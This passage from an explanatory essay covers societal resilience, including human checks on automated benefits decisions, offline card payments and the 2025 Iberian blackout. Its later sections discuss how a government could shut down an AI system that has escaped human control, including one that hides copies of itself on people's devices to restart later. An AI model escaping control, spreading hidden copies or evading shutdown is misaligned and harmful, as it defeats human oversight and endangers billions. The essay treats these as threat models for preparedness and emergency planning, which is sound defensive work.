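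Time is another limit. If the agency's 60 staff tried to read all 10,000 daily decisions, they would have less than three minutes for each. If the system got 50 of them wrong and the staff caught 39%, as in the programming experiment, about 30 errors would get through every day. If the staff instead worked through 1,500 random cases from scratch, they would find only seven or eight of the 50 errors, but they would keep in practice and be able to estimate the system's error rate. They could catch more of the harmful errors by choosing cases in which a mistake would leave someone without money for food or rent.

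At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags, so that screeners see targets more often and managers can measure how many they find. The agency could plant wrong decisions in the same way, provided it removes them before any letter goes out.

### A country without cards or power

Some failures stop services across a whole country at once, so a business can't borrow staff from a neighbour with the same problem. In a payment outage, for example, a shop with plenty of food can't sell it to people whose cards don't work.

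A card payment normally needs approval from the customer's bank. For an offline payment, the shop's terminal checks a digital signature from the card's chip, and the chip can check the PIN and track how much the customer has spent since the card last connected to the bank. The shop stores the payments and sends them when the connection returns. Nobody can check the account balance in the meantime, so the bank limits offline spending, and somebody has to bear the loss if the account is empty. Sweden, where people rarely use cash, set a target of making offline card payments possible for essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel by July 2026.

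On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after half past twelve. The cause was technical, not an attack. Voltage rose too high, and power stations disconnected to prevent damage, which drove the voltage higher still. Trains stopped, and many shops took only cash because card terminals need electricity. Mobile networks gradually failed as the batteries at their masts ran down. Hospitals ran on generators. Three members of one Spanish family died from the fumes of a generator they were using at home.

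Engineers restarted the grid using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Portugal had its supply back around midnight, and Spain's transmission grid was live again by about four in the morning. The recovery was fast, but it was helped by mostly undamaged equipment and by neighbours that still had power. A shutdown across several countries would remove the neighbours' help.

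### Shutting down an AI system that nobody controls

A government might one day have to cause such a failure on purpose. Gruetzemacher considers what it could do about an AI system that has escaped human control and depends on computers, networks and electricity to keep running. His mildest measures would disrupt at most a single data centre. The next class includes switching off whole cloud regions, cutting network connections and disabling robots. He reserves the most severe measure, an emergency shutdown of power and production, for a threat to humanity's control over its own future, because the shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

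He argues that preparing for a shutdown makes it more likely that leaders will order one when they should. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, H the harm a shutdown would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown. Ordering it is worthwhile if

p > C / H

If the AI could do £1,000 billion of damage and the shutdown would cost £200 billion, leaders should order the shutdown only if they think the threat is at least 20% likely to be real. If offline payments, food stocks and practised staff cut the cost to £50 billion, that threshold falls to 5%. Deskilling raises the cost of a shutdown with each service that people can no longer run by hand.

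A shutdown is certain to do harm, even though the threat may be uncertain. Preparation reduces that harm but doesn't help anyone determine whether the alarm is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it may be impossible to verify a threat quickly with high confidence. A lower threshold for ordering a shutdown also means more false alarms. If people die in a needless shutdown, the next government may refuse to order a necessary one.

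A shutdown might also fail. An AI that had hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices could start again when the networks came back, so Gruetzemacher wants the threat eliminated before anyone relaxes the measures. The only reliable ways he has to do this are replacing the equipment or leaving it off. A country acting alone could not reach copies abroad.

An off switch is also a danger, since the hackers behind the Ukrainian blackout cut the power with the operators' own controls. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes physical switches that nobody can bypass through a computer, and a restart that needs two people. He also wants automatic shutoffs to disconnect the system by default if the shutoff mechanism is compromised. That default is sensible for a data centre, but cutting power to a hospital could kill patients.

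The argument is strongest for preparations that would be useful even without a threat from AI. A town with stored food and a working paper system for its pharmacy is better off in an ordinary blackout. The argument is weaker where Gruetzemacher suggests that a resilient society would deter an AI from trying to take over. This assumes that the AI would weigh its chances and prefer to wait, which nobody can test in advance.

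### Plans and rehearsals

Several research groups, including Apollo Research and the American policy institute RAND, have written plans for responding to a loss of control of an AI system, but governments have done less. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's main assessment of security risks leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. That excludes much of what people fear from advanced AI. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to start from what a government would need to be able to do. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, the government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to switch the computers off.

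A research team listed 65 capabilities for responding to AI emergencies and rated 13 of them against a range of imagined crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, so one missing capability could defeat the whole response. Responses to attacks that used AI to help with hacking or biological weapons could rely more on existing arrangements. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two people judging each capability, so the results mainly demonstrate the method. Britain already does something similar for other emergencies. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for flaws in the assessment.

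Exercises on AI have been modest. In June 2024 the American agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to talk through an AI security incident. North American power companies rehearse attacks on the grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx. Participants in discussions like these can discover that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they can't find out whether 60 people can still decide 1,500 cases in a day. The benefits agency could test that by switching its system off for one working day while keeping it ready to restart.
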